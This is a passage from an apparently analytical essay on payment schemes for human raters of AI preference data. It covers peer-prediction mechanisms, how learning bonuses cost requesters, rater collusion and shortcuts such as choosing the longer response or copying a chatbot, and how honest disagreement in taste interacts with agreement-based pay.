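Random thresholds are wasteful because most lead to a bonus that is too high or too low. In Liu and Chen's second mechanism, the requester tosses a weighted coin before each comparison. If it lands heads, the requester runs a learning round using the four steps above. Otherwise, the requester picks the bonus and threshold that look best for group agreement, based on costs stated in earlier learning rounds. Raters who state a cost above that threshold again enter a lottery. Because the estimates rest on fewer reports, each report has more influence and raters have more reason to overstate their costs, but nearly honest reporting is still an approximate equilibrium.

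With the best setting, the chance of a learning round at comparison t out of T is log(T)/t^(1/3), capped at 1. Liu and Chen measure the mechanism by its *regret*, the total payoff the requester loses compared with using the best bonus from the start. They prove that regret grows no faster than T^(2/3) log T. Dividing by T gives a bound per comparison, shown here with natural logarithms and constants ignored.

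| Comparisons | Share spent on learning | Bound on loss per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60% | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 21% | 0.14 |

In the example with three raters, full effort was worth only 0.25 on this scale, so a loss of 0.43 would exceed the whole benefit of the bonus. Using a hundred times as many comparisons would shrink the bound only to a third of its size, and reaching 0.01 would take more than 12 billion comparisons. The actual loss could be well below the bound. The missing constants could raise or lower these figures, but not the share of learning rounds, which follows directly from the coin.

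Most of this loss comes from the learning rounds. If the requester runs only learning rounds, the expected loss on the next comparison is of the order of the square root of log(T)/T, which is 0.03 after 10,000 comparisons. A requester who could reuse the estimate in later contracts would therefore benefit much more from it, provided the later raters and comparisons were similar.

### Returning raters and their stated costs

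In Liu and Chen's method, the requester estimates P_L from how often raters match with no bonus, and P_H from how often they match with a bonus large enough for full effort. In the example, those match rates are 52% and 68%. But the formula for the full-effort bonus contains P_L and P_H, so the requester has to start with a very large bonus. Estimating the 52% rate to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 comparisons, each with two labels. Even then, P_L could be from 0.57 to 0.62, and the full-effort bonus from $3.63 to $4.69. Conscientious raters who read without a bonus would also raise the estimate of P_L.

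The mechanism also relies on raters to put a price on their effort, which most people have never had to do. Raters who decline to name a price go into the lottery almost every time and collect bonuses without reading. A rater with a typical cost of 25 cents gains only about 6 cents per comparison by stating it honestly, which may be too little to justify the effort.

The safeguards against lying also fail when raters lie as a group. If all raters overstate their costs by 10 cents, only 40% appear to have costs of 30 cents or less, and the bonus for that threshold rises from $3.41 to $4.17. They all benefit because each rater's bonus depends on the costs the others state. Liu and Chen expect collusion to be much harder to rule out when the same workers keep returning.

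### When some raters are always slower

The model draws new costs for every comparison, but real raters also differ in lasting ways, such as reading speed and fluency in the language.

Suppose reading always costs half of a large pool 10 cents and the other half 40 cents. A bonus of $1.25 is just enough to get the fast raters to read. The slow raters guess on every comparison and still collect an average of 67.5 cents each time. If the requester sent every comparison to the fast raters, a bonus of 83 cents would get all of them to read. The average payment per label would fall from 73 to 57 cents, and average accuracy would rise from 70% to 80%. Liu and Chen's mechanism has no step for dropping raters, because dropping them would be pointless if costs were drawn afresh each time.

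*From Novice to Expert* (2026) makes the opposite assumption, that each worker has a fixed but unknown cost. Its method selects workers by the ratio of estimated quality to cost, and allows for workers improving with practice up to a point. The method was designed for crowdsensing, and the paper's experiments use synthetic workers. If a requester applied it to costs that raters reported themselves, raters would have an incentive to understate their costs, because a lower reported cost would bring them more work.

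If the requester needs the slow raters too, it must offer everyone a bonus of $3.33 to get full effort. The fast raters would read for 83 cents, so the requester could save money by setting a separate bonus for each rater. But a fast rater earns an average of $2.27 per comparison from the larger bonus and 57 cents from the smaller one, and so would gain $1.70 per comparison, or $1,700 over a thousand comparisons, by passing for slow.

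*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies the same problem in a market where a seller repeatedly sets a price for one buyer. The buyer can turn down good offers early on to get lower prices later. If the buyer values future gains as much as present ones, the seller's loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever pricing algorithm the seller uses. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) describes the equivalent for paid work, in which an agent underperforms at low pay to push the pay up. It shows that the principal can still learn with low regret if the agent discounts future earnings, but raters on a six-week contract have little reason to do so.

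Liu and Chen's mechanism avoids this problem by never using a rater's own reports to set that rater's bonus, so it can't offer personal bonuses. A requester could also promise not to exploit what raters reveal. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) finds that such a promise is more credible when the principal deals with many agents, because breaking it once would stop all future agents from revealing anything. This would work with raters only if they would find out that the requester had broken the promise.

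### Learning from matches alone

In a follow-up from the same year, Liu and Chen (2016), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, dropped the cost reports, which they called "arguably undesirable for practical applications". The requester posts a bonus and observes how often raters match. If they match with probability m, their average accuracy is

1/2 + √(2m − 1)/2

The requester tries a range of bonuses, estimates the accuracy each one produces, and then uses the one with the best balance of accuracy and cost. The requester doesn't need to know F or P_H, only a lower bound on P_L that is above one half. Unlike plain output agreement, the payment rule also takes into account raters' labels on other comparisons.

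Raters could still slack off at low bonuses to make the requester think that careful work requires a larger bonus. To prevent this, the requester splits the pool at random into two groups, compares raters with partners from their own group, and sets each group's bonus using only the other group's matches. No rater's labels can then affect the size of their own future bonus.

Liu and Chen also consider a pact in which all raters refuse to read unless the bonus is higher than they need. They show that the pact isn't an equilibrium, because a rater whose cost is low enough gains by breaking it. With P_L = 0.6 and a $2 bonus, for example, reading is worth up to 8 cents even if nobody else reads. The argument would fail with P_L = 0.5, because reading alone would then be worth nothing.

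The requester learns more slowly without cost reports. The regret bound for T comparisons is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 comparisons, the requester tries ten bonus levels about 920 times each, so testing uses 92% of the comparisons. With a million comparisons, testing uses 44%.

Lasting differences in how much effort raters need to label carefully are also a problem here. Suppose the pool has five fast raters and five slow ones. In about one in five random splits, at least four of the slow raters land in the same group. The requester then sets that group's bonus by observing mostly fast raters, and probably sets it too low. Further comparisons don't correct the error, because the groups stay the same. A larger pool would make lopsided splits rarer.

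The follow-up does allow for lasting differences in accuracy between raters. In a large group with an average accuracy of 0.72, a rater who matches others 63% of the time is probably right about 80% of the time, while one who matches 54% of the time is probably right about 60% of the time. The requester could use these estimates to find raters who seldom read, though this part of the analysis doesn't cover whether raters would change their behaviour in response.

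### Newer methods

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing*, object that the posted-price method requires workers to play an equilibrium at every step, which is hard to achieve in practice. In their method, a program estimates the correct answers from all the labels together, pays workers according to how well they agree with those estimates, and learns by trial and error how large the payments should be. Workers may differ in both effort cost and accuracy. However, full effort is guaranteed only if the payment scale is high enough for the worker whose effort costs most relative to the accuracy it adds, so one slow rater can raise what the requester pays everyone.

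Hu and colleagues tested the program on ten simulated workers who labelled 100 tasks at each step. With fully rational workers, it did slightly worse than the best fixed payment scale, scoring 27.2 against 27.6. With workers who gradually shifted towards whatever had paid off before, it scored 15.7 against 11.7, because it could change the payment as they learned. Real raters are probably more like the second kind. The program settled on a good policy in fewer than 100 episodes, but at 2,800 tasks per episode, that could mean more than 200,000 tasks.

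*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) addresses uncertainty about workers' accuracy instead of their costs. In one of its examples, two workers label pictures, and effort costs each of them 0.1. Paying 5/32 for a match and charging the same for a mismatch just covers the effort if both are right 90% of the time, but not if they are right only 80% of the time. A payment and charge of 1 would keep them working honestly at any accuracy down to about 66%. The requester therefore starts with generous payments and reduces them as the estimates of accuracy improve.

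The excess payment grows only with the square root of the number of tasks, and Han and colleagues prove that no method can reliably keep workers honest and do better in the worst case. But they assume that effort costs every worker the same known amount and that workers think only about the current task. The method also starts with a phase in which the requester checks answers against the truth, which isn't possible for most preference labels. In a simulation with a million tasks, this phase lasted about 100,000 tasks.

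*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adjusts the weight of each rater's preference labels over time so that raters do best by reporting their preferences truthfully. But it assumes raters already have a preference for each pair of responses, so it doesn't address how to get them to read the responses.

Two other papers suggest that slow learning isn't peculiar to Liu and Chen's methods. In *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) study a requester who sees only the outcome of each task while workers with hidden costs choose whether to make an effort. They prove that when costs vary, the best possible worst-case regret is of order T^(2/3). In *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026) reach the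 same rate, up to logarithmic factors, for any task with two possible outcomes, even if workers can choose among more than two levels of effort.

Poiani and colleagues show that if every worker has the same fixed hidden cost, total regret falls to about the square root of the number of tasks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret per task after 10,000 tasks is 0.01, compared with 0.05 when costs vary. Fixed costs would make learning faster if raters responded honestly to each offer, but they also make it more profitable for a returning rater to mislead the requester.

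Poiani and colleagues mention a bonus for agreeing with other workers as a possible application. But their model assumes that a worker who makes an effort always has the same chance of a good outcome. Under output agreement, that chance changes with every bonus the requester tries, because the bonus affects how many other workers make the effort to read.

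## Agreement without effort: fixed answers, shared shortcuts and AI

The calculations so far assume that raters who don't read make mistakes independently. They can earn more by coordinating on the same answer. At the $4.17 bonus for full effort, careful raters earn an average of $2.83 per comparison, minus the cost of reading, while raters who all pick the first response earn $4.17 without reading anything. Raising the bonus widens this gap, because careful raters miss out on an average of 32% of the bonus, whatever its size.

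Liu and Chen concede that their model does not prevent this. They think the requester could rule out such collusion in one-off tasks with a method from Dasgupta and Ghosh's *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013).

Raters who all reversed their labels would earn no more than honest raters, but a reward model trained on the reversed labels would give the worse responses higher scores.

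### Deducting the agreement that comes free

Dasgupta and Ghosh call it blind agreement when raters match without having judged anything. Blind agreement appears even between labels on different questions. If two raters always pick the first response, one rater's label on the wine stain question matches the other's label on a tax question and on every other question. Careful raters, by contrast, match more often on the same comparison than on two unrelated ones.

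To score a label, the requester picks a partner who labelled the same comparison and notes whether the two labels match. The requester then looks at some comparisons that only the rater labelled, and an equal number that only the partner labelled. If the rater chose the first response in a share x of theirs, and the partner in a share y, the score is

match − [xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)]

where "match" is 1 or 0. The part in brackets is how often the two would match by tossing coins weighted to fit their own records. The requester multiplies the score by a sum of money, the scale, which takes the place of the bonus B.

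The table gives average scores when the requester randomises which response comes first but shows both raters the same order.

| What both raters do | Match rate | Deduction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and report honestly, right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Read and report the opposite | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Flip a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always pick the first response | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

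If both raters always pick the first response, each scores 1 under plain agreement and 0 after the deduction. The deduction does not change the incentive to read as long as the partner picks the first response half the time, because it then averages one half whatever the rater does. Honest reading still scores 0.18 more than guessing, so the earlier bonus levels for raters who guess at random still apply, including the $2.78 for full effort when that effort costs up to 50 cents.

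Individual scores can be negative. When both shares are one half, a rater loses as much for a mismatch as they earn for a match, as in Witkowski and colleagues' scheme. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to every score so that no rater ends up owing the requester money. With a scale of $2.78, this adds $2.78 per comparison to every rater's pay, including those who guess.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work on every comparison is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays any rater more. The proof allows raters to differ in accuracy, and to work on some comparisons and guess on others. It assumes that raters who make an effort are right more than half the time, that they don't know who their partners are, and that they can't single out comparisons on which their partners are likely to do worse. The claim about pay also requires comparisons to look alike until a rater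 makes an effort. Raters would earn the same as under honest reporting if they all worked carefully but reported the opposite of their judgments.

Everyone guessing also remains an equilibrium, as under plain output agreement. To remove it, Dasgupta and Ghosh add a few trusted raters who always work honestly, such as teaching assistants when students grade each other. They prove that any share of trusted raters, however small, is enough, and that the requester needn't know who they are. But the proof doesn't establish how large the payments must be. If 1% of partners are trusted, the rest guess, and reading costs 10 cents, a rater who starts reading gains 0.18 times the payment scale on one comparison in a hundred. The scale would have to be about $56 to cover the cost of reading, and once everyone was reading, each rater would earn an average of $10 per comparison.

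With preference comparisons, the requester can defend against fixed answers more simply by shuffling the order of the two responses separately for each rater. Two raters who always pick the first response then choose the same response only half the time, even without a deduction.

### Choosing the longer response

Separate shuffling can't stop raters from using a rule that picks the same response wherever it appears, such as choosing the longer one, which takes only a glance. If everyone does this, every pair of labels matches. The longer response comes first in about half of the comparisons, so each rater's record looks balanced and the deduction is only 0.5. The crowd scores 1 under plain agreement and 0.5 after the deduction, compared with 0.18 for careful work. Honest raters couldn't beat 0.5, since that is what they would score if they were never wrong.

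The method fails here because raters can tell comparisons apart without effort. A rater and the partner can both see at a glance that the first response is longer in one comparison and shorter in the next. The deduction removes agreement that stays the same across comparisons, but agreement based on length varies with the comparison, just as honest agreement does.

Raters can all end up judging by length without conspiring. Suppose the longer response is better 60% of the time, which would explain why raters who didn't read were right 60% of the time in the earlier example. Among careful raters, someone who goes by length scores 0.06 and would do better to read. Among raters who go by length, someone who reads also scores 0.06, while the others score 0.5. Once more than about 21% of the other raters go by length, even a rater who could read for free would earn more by doing the same. If reading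 costs 10 cents and the scale is $2.78, that threshold falls to 15%.

Length is easy to deal with because the requester can measure it too. If the requester calculates the deduction only from comparisons in which the longer response is in the same position, raters who choose by length match on all of them and score zero. But raters could also choose by the number of bullet points, the friendlier opening or the presence of a table, and the requester has to anticipate each cue.

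### Whether peer prediction makes things worse

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that a better deduction won't solve this problem. They consider every payment rule that uses only the raters' reports, works for any group of three or more, and doesn't require the requester to know how careful judgments are distributed. These rules include output agreement and Dasgupta and Ghosh's method.

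The proof compares two kinds of information that any such rule can draw out of raters. If one pays more, there could be a job in which that kind is a worthless cue and the other is the judgment that the requester wants. Payments depend only on the reports, so raters in that job earn more by reporting the cue. If the judgment takes effort and the cue doesn't, raters prefer the cue even when the two pay equally. Every such rule therefore has some job in which all raters prefer the shortcut. The theorem doesn't imply that every job is like that, but choosing between two responses of visibly different lengths could easily be one.

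Gao and colleagues recommend occasional checks instead. A trusted evaluator labels a random share of the comparisons. Raters earn a bonus for matching the evaluator on those and receive flat pay for the rest. The evaluator can make mistakes but must judge independently of the cue.

To see why they think peer prediction makes things worse, suppose that reading costs 10 cents, that raters and the evaluator are each right 80% of the time, and that length is unrelated to quality. The requester scores matches with the evaluator the same way as matches between raters, with a scale of $5. Reading then adds 90 cents to a rater's expected pay on a checked comparison, so checking 11% of comparisons makes reading worthwhile, whatever other raters do.

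If the requester also pays for agreement between raters on the unchecked comparisons, a crowd that judges by length earns $2.50 on each one, while a careful crowd earns 90 cents. Because agreement pay rewards judging by length, which the checks are meant to discourage, the requester must now check 68% of comparisons before careful work becomes the better choice for all raters. Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed under any of the rules they examined, provided raters have a cue that they can read without effort and that varies evenly from one object to the next.

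That result counts only the checks needed to guarantee that honest work earns the highest reward. Gao and colleagues had student grading in mind, where the rewards are marks, so they treat payments as free. A requester who pays in dollars would also care about the size of the bonuses.

*Spot Check Equivalence* replies to them and sets out to "refute, or at least qualify" the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. It points to simulations in which peer prediction responded to a worker's effort about as strongly as random checks on 20% of tasks, provided the other workers were already trying fairly hard. But it assumes that workers report whatever they observe and choose only how much effort to make, which leaves out raters who all judge responses by length. The two results are compatible, because agreement pay may replace many checks when raters are already judging the responses carefully,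 yet fail to get them to start doing so.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, accept the problem and change what the requester asks for. One of their examples is the question "Which US state is closest to Africa?" Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert whose pay depends on matching other people should say Florida. But the expert usually knows that others will say Florida, whereas those who guess Florida don't know what the expert knows. The requester can use this asymmetry by asking for both the expert's own answer and the answer less informed people would give.

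In another of their examples, ten people grade an essay as good or bad. Half of all essays are good, and writing quality matches content quality in 80% of all essays. Length is unrelated to either. The table shows what happens when all the graders judge the same feature.

| Feature that graders judge | Match rate | Score after deduction | One grader right about quality | Majority right about quality |
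|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 58% | 0.08 | 70% | 90% |
| Writing | 82% | 0.32 | 74% | 80% |
| Length | 100% | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

Graders earn more from the kinds of judgment that are less useful to the requester when combined. A single grader who looks only at the writing is right about quality more often than one who tries to judge quality directly. But the requester is still worse off, because graders who look only at the writing are all misled by the same essays, so adding more of them doesn't help.

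Kong and Schoenebeck propose having graders report easy-to-judge features as well as their own judgment, and paying them only for what the judgment adds. If the requester scored agreement separately among well-written and badly written essays, graders who looked only at the writing would score zero and those who judged quality would score 0.05, so the payment per point would have to be large. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) applies the same idea to scientific papers, where length and topic offer reviewers similar shortcuts. Depending on the version of the method, the requester must either know which features are easy to judge or learn this from the reports, which takes many tasks per person.

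### Raters who copy an AI

A rater can now paste both responses into a chatbot and ask which is better. The chatbot's choice varies from one comparison to the next, as it would if the rater always picked the longer response, and two raters who use the same chatbot will usually get the same answer. The chatbot also predicts what people prefer much better than length does, so a rater who copies its answers will often agree with honest raters too.

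Nobody seems to know how many preference raters copy their choices from a language model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which up to 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise texts. That figure is three years old and concerns writing, which takes more work than choosing between two responses. However, copied choices are harder to catch than copied writing, because AI-text detectors only work on text.

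Zhang and colleagues propose that the requester also get labels from an AI, and reward only the agreement that those labels can't explain. The requester picks a comparison that the rater and a partner both labelled, and a second one that the partner labelled and on which the AI made the same choice as on the first. The rater gains a point if both gave the same label on the first comparison, and loses a point if the rater's label on the first matches the partner's label on the second. The score is the average over many such draws. If both copied the AI, their labels match both times and the score is zero. Honest raters match more often on the same comparison than across the two, because both sometimes notice that the AI chose the worse response.

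This works against every kind of cheating if the requester's AI labels account for everything the copiers' labels share with each other and with the truth. Zhang and colleagues tested that condition with five models, including GPT-4, and found that it generally did not hold. Even when the same model labelled a dataset three times, two sets of labels remained related after accounting for the third.

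A weaker condition held when the requester used the same model as the copiers. After accounting for the AI labels, two people's labels were more closely related than either two AI labels or a person's label and an AI's. This is enough for honest raters to outscore those who judge some comparisons themselves and copy or guess on the rest. It doesn't cover raters who combine their own judgment with the AI's on the same comparison, a strategy that Zhang and colleagues consider complex and impractical. But it seems plausible that a rater would read both responses, find them close and go with the chatbot's choice, which is one way of combining the two.

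Zhang and colleagues tried the method on 10,461 preference comparisons, each labelled by two ordinary raters and two experts. They replaced some of the raters with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, guessed at random or mostly gave the most common label. They measured how often a real rater outscored a cheat, where 0.5 means no better than chance.

| Scoring method | Average | Worst tenth of trials, at most |
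|---|---|---|
| Plain output agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Deduction from other tasks | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Estimating each rater's accuracy statistically | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Counting only matches that contradict the AI | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Deduction that accounts for AI labels | 0.85 | 0.77 |

In the worst trials, the older methods ranked cheats above real raters more often than not. The new method helped far more here than on three sets of labels for offensive comments, where the ordinary deduction already scored between 0.84 and 0.92. Running the AI on half of the comparisons was usually enough to beat the ordinary deduction. If the requester doesn't know which model raters use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with each likely model and taking the lowest.

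At a score of 0.85, a cheat still outscores a real rater 15% of the time, which is a lot if pay depends on the score. The cheats were also simulated and couldn't adapt. Copiers who each used a different model would be harder to account for, although Zhang and colleagues note that older methods can catch them because their answers agree less with one another. The models in the test were also much weaker than those a rater can use today.

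Accounting for the AI leaves other shortcuts in place. If the AI's choices are unrelated to length, raters who choose the longer response still score 0.5. The requester could group comparisons by both the AI's choice and the position of the longer response, but the groups soon become too small as more cues are added. Five cues would produce 32 groups. Raters in this dataset labelled about 180 comparisons each, so each rater would have fewer than six per group on average.

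A better AI also reduces what honest raters can earn. Suppose they are right 80% of the time and the AI's errors are independent of theirs. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they score 0.065 after the deduction. If it is right 99% of the time, they score 0.007, and the scale needed to justify 10 cents' worth of reading rises from $1.54 to about $14. With such an AI, a requester would have little reason to buy labels from people who are right only 80% of the time, unless those people could catch the AI's remaining mistakes.

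### When the AI is almost always right

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* examines the case where people try to catch those mistakes. The requester shows each worker the AI's answer, which is wrong with a small probability ε. A worker who makes no effort accepts it, while one who makes an effort finds and corrects some of the errors. Effort matters only when the AI is wrong, so it can raise the worker's accuracy by at most ε.

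If checking the AI's answer costs a rater 10 cents and catches every error, checking is worthwhile only if the payment per correct answer, R, times the AI's error rate, ε, is at least 10 cents. R must be at least $1 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $10 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and $100 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time, and nearly all of that money pays for answers that would have been correct without checking.

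The paper proves that when pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error rate. For other rules that pay more for better accuracy, it derives a lower bound that grows with log(1/ε) if workers value every dollar equally. That bound also has no upper limit, but it grows much more slowly, only tripling as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%.

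The proof of the second bound requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate. A requester who knows the error rate can avoid the bound by paying for whole batches. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a worker who checks nothing has a 37% chance of getting all 100 answers in a batch right. A $16 bonus for a perfect batch would justify $10 worth of effort to check all 100. That is 16 cents per answer, instead of the $10 per answer needed when each is paid for separately. But this works only when careful workers almost never err and the requester can check the whole batch. Preference raters who are right 80% of the time would almost never produce a perfect batch, and the requester would have no way to identify one.

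According to the paper, these results also cover payment for agreement with other workers. It treats the other workers' answers as random and independent, so being correct always makes a match more likely. This assumption is reasonable if the other workers check the AI's answers, but if they accept the same AI's answers, they are wrong whenever it is wrong, and a rater who corrects an error loses the match.

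With two possible answers, a bonus B for matching and a share s of other raters who catch every error, checking changes the expected bonus by

ε × (2s − 1) × B

If an AI is wrong 5% of the time and the bonus is $4, checking its answers earns a rater an extra 20 cents on average when everyone else checks, 10 cents when three quarters of the others do, and nothing when half do. When nobody else checks, checking loses the rater 20 cents on average, on top of the effort. The claim therefore holds only when most other raters check. When fewer than half do, agreement pay does worse than the theorem predicts, because no bonus is large enough to make checking worthwhile and a larger one makes copying more attractive.

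The paper's remedy is to plant errors in a random share of tasks. The requester makes the AI show a wrong answer and pays a bonus to workers who correct it. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is $2, checking earns an average of 10 cents per task, however accurate the AI is. In simulations, the method cut the budget needed for equally precise estimates by about 80% with survey data and about 70% with protein data.

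Workers mustn't be able to spot the planted errors without checking. The requester can plant errors by altering the AI's answers or by reusing real mistakes that people corrected in the past. Altering answers is easy to do on a large scale but may produce unnatural mistakes. Workers can suspect that certain tasks contain planted errors, as long as they can't rule out the others. In a simulation where workers underestimated the chance of a planted error by a fifth, the method still beat the alternatives.

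For preference labels, planting an error would mean recommending the worse response. The recommendation is a single choice, so raters can't detect the error from an unnatural style. But a rater could ask a second chatbot and, where the two disagreed, collect the bonus by siding with the second one, without reading anything. When the requester doesn't control the AI, the paper suggests adding tasks that the AI is known to get wrong, though it concedes that this may distort the mix of tasks.

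With only two options, a rater can also exploit the scheme by rejecting every recommendation, which catches every planted error and earns every bonus. This loophole doesn't arise in the paper's model because a worker who makes no effort always accepts the AI's answer. To close it, the requester would also need comparisons where it knew the recommendation was right, and would have to charge raters for rejecting those. Together with the planted errors, these comparisons would form a set of golden questions, which are tasks whose answers the requester knows in advance.

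Most comparisons offer no such answers. The requester could plant errors in lopsided pairs, where one response plainly ignores the instructions, but a rater can judge those in seconds and still not read the close ones carefully. In close pairs, careful readers may sincerely prefer the response the requester counts as wrong. If 30% of them do, checking is worth 7 cents to a rater instead of 10, and a rater whose effort costs 10 cents stops reading. A rater who reads anyway and knows their taste is unusual can earn more by reporting what they expect the requester to prefer.

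## Truthful answers when raters differ in taste

The same temptation arises when the bonus depends on other raters. Someone who likes short answers will lose most bonuses by saying so if most other raters like long ones. The earlier calculations avoided this problem by assuming that one of the two responses is really better. Under that assumption, a careful rater's own judgment is also the best guide to what other careful raters will report, but it may not be when tastes differ.

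### What a correct label could be

Suppose one response to the wine stain question gives ten detailed steps and the other gives the same method in two sentences. The rater's choice should depend on what the requester wants the label for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can *extend* the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to consider. They can supply *evidence*, either about a fact or about what the public prefers. Or they can have *authority*, as a representative sample of the public whose choices the developers agree to follow. What counts as an honest answer depends on the role.

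| Rater's role | What an honest rater reports | Is agreement a sign of good labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developers' judgment | The response the developers would choose | Yes |
| Evidence about a fact | The response they believe is correct | Yes |
| Evidence about public preferences | Their own preference, as one of a representative sample | No |
| Authority | The response they think the assistant should give | No |

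Developers often check labels by measuring how often raters agree, and output agreement pays raters based on the same measure. Coyne argues that this check makes sense when raters are all trying to meet one standard, whether it comes from the developers or from the facts. It doesn't suit raters who are giving their own views or deciding on the public's behalf, because nobody should expect a representative group to agree.

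A requester can also learn about public preferences by asking each rater "Which would most people prefer?" That question has one right answer, so agreement pay suits it. But paying for matches effectively turns "Which do you prefer?" into the same question, regardless of the instructions.

Instructions often leave the rater's role unclear. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and when choosing raters, they counted it against applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. But they told raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without explaining whose idea of helpfulness to apply. Coyne suspects that instructions like these partly explain why raters often disagree, and recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities. Requesters could then pay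 for agreement on factual accuracy or on whether a response fits the company's house style, but not on questions where they want to hear the public's differing views.

### How often raters disagree, and why

*TaP* (2025) reports that people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled comparisons, above the 60–75% found elsewhere. AI models that labelled the same comparisons agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, so two raters who each copied a different model would probably match more often than two who judged for themselves.

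In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. Preferences diverged on 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other. The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and noted likely causes, sometimes several for one pair.

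| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts influenced more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than raters' errors. That probably overstates the evidence, because they inferred the causes from the responses. A rater who chose at random between two responses of very different lengths would look just like one who prefers short answers.

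Some raters may have no preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on research into opinion surveys, where people asked the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers. They distinguish genuine preferences from *non-attitudes*, which people invent to satisfy the questioner, and from preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever catches their attention. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but are concerned about questions of value, such as whether an answer is politically neutral.

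Giving raters the same comparison twice helps separate taste from carelessness. Suppose a rater always makes the same choice when paying attention and picks at random otherwise. If raters repeat their own choice 82% of the time, they must be paying attention 80% of the time, independently on each viewing. Both choices are then careful in 64% of pairs, and half of the remaining 36% match by luck. If two different raters match 66% of the time, their choices must match 75% of the time when both are careful. Of the 34 percentage points of disagreement, 16 come from taste and 18 from guessing. Repetition can't show whether raters interpret the question the same way, though. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who takes it to mean "supportive" can both be perfectly consistent while answering different questions.

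Training can erase disagreement even when raters report it honestly. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that developers can collect diverse opinions and still train an assistant towards a single acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the majority's labels from HelpSteer2. Where raters agreed, it scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average, on a five-point scale. Where raters had strong and opposite preferences, it still scored them 1.34 points apart. A model that predicted a range of scores for each response better detected divided opinion, but no later step can restore disagreement that raters hide to earn a bonus.

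### Expecting to be outvoted

Paying raters simply for agreeing draws out honest answers only if each rater expects their own opinion to be the most common one. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) call this condition *self-dominating* in *Peer Truth Serum*. Careful judgments of fact usually meet it, since raters who are usually right also usually match each other.

Another condition, easier to meet when there are two answers, is that opinions are *self-predicting*. This means that people who hold an opinion raise their estimate of how many others hold it, even if they still think it is a minority view. Faltings and colleagues give the example of a customer who dislikes a product with an excellent reputation. The customer may decide that they got a bad sample and that most buyers are satisfied, though perhaps not quite as many as they had thought.

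Let Pr(y) be the chance that another rater holds opinion y, as estimated before forming an opinion, and Pr(y | x) the same chance as estimated by someone who holds opinion x. For every alternative y, the conditions are:

Self-dominating: Pr(x | x) > Pr(y | x)

Self-predicting: Pr(x | x) / Pr(x) > Pr(y | x) / Pr(y)

A rater about to compare the long and short answers about the wine stain expects 80% of people to prefer the long one, and is as confident as if eight of ten people they asked had chosen it. After reading both, the rater prefers the short one. Counting their own preference as an eleventh person's, they now expect 8 in 11 others to prefer the long answer and 3 in 11 the short one.

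If everyone else is honest, this rater matches with probability 0.27 by answering honestly and 0.73 by conforming. Their opinion is self-predicting, because their estimate of support for the short answer rose from 20% to 27%, but it isn't self-dominating, because 27% is still a minority. A larger bonus increases the expected reward for conforming by more than the expected reward for honesty.

Plain agreement pay can fail to reward honesty even when opinions are less lopsided than this. If raters have the same degree of confidence as before, it rewards honesty from both kinds of rater only if they initially expect support for the short answer to be between 45% and 55%. That range narrows as raters learn more about the crowd.

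If everyone conforms, every label favours the long response. Honest raters would have split 80–20, and under the Bradley-Terry formula a reward model trained on their labels would score the two responses about 1.4 apart. Unanimous labels would keep pushing the scores apart for as long as training continued.

### Dividing the bonus by how common an answer is

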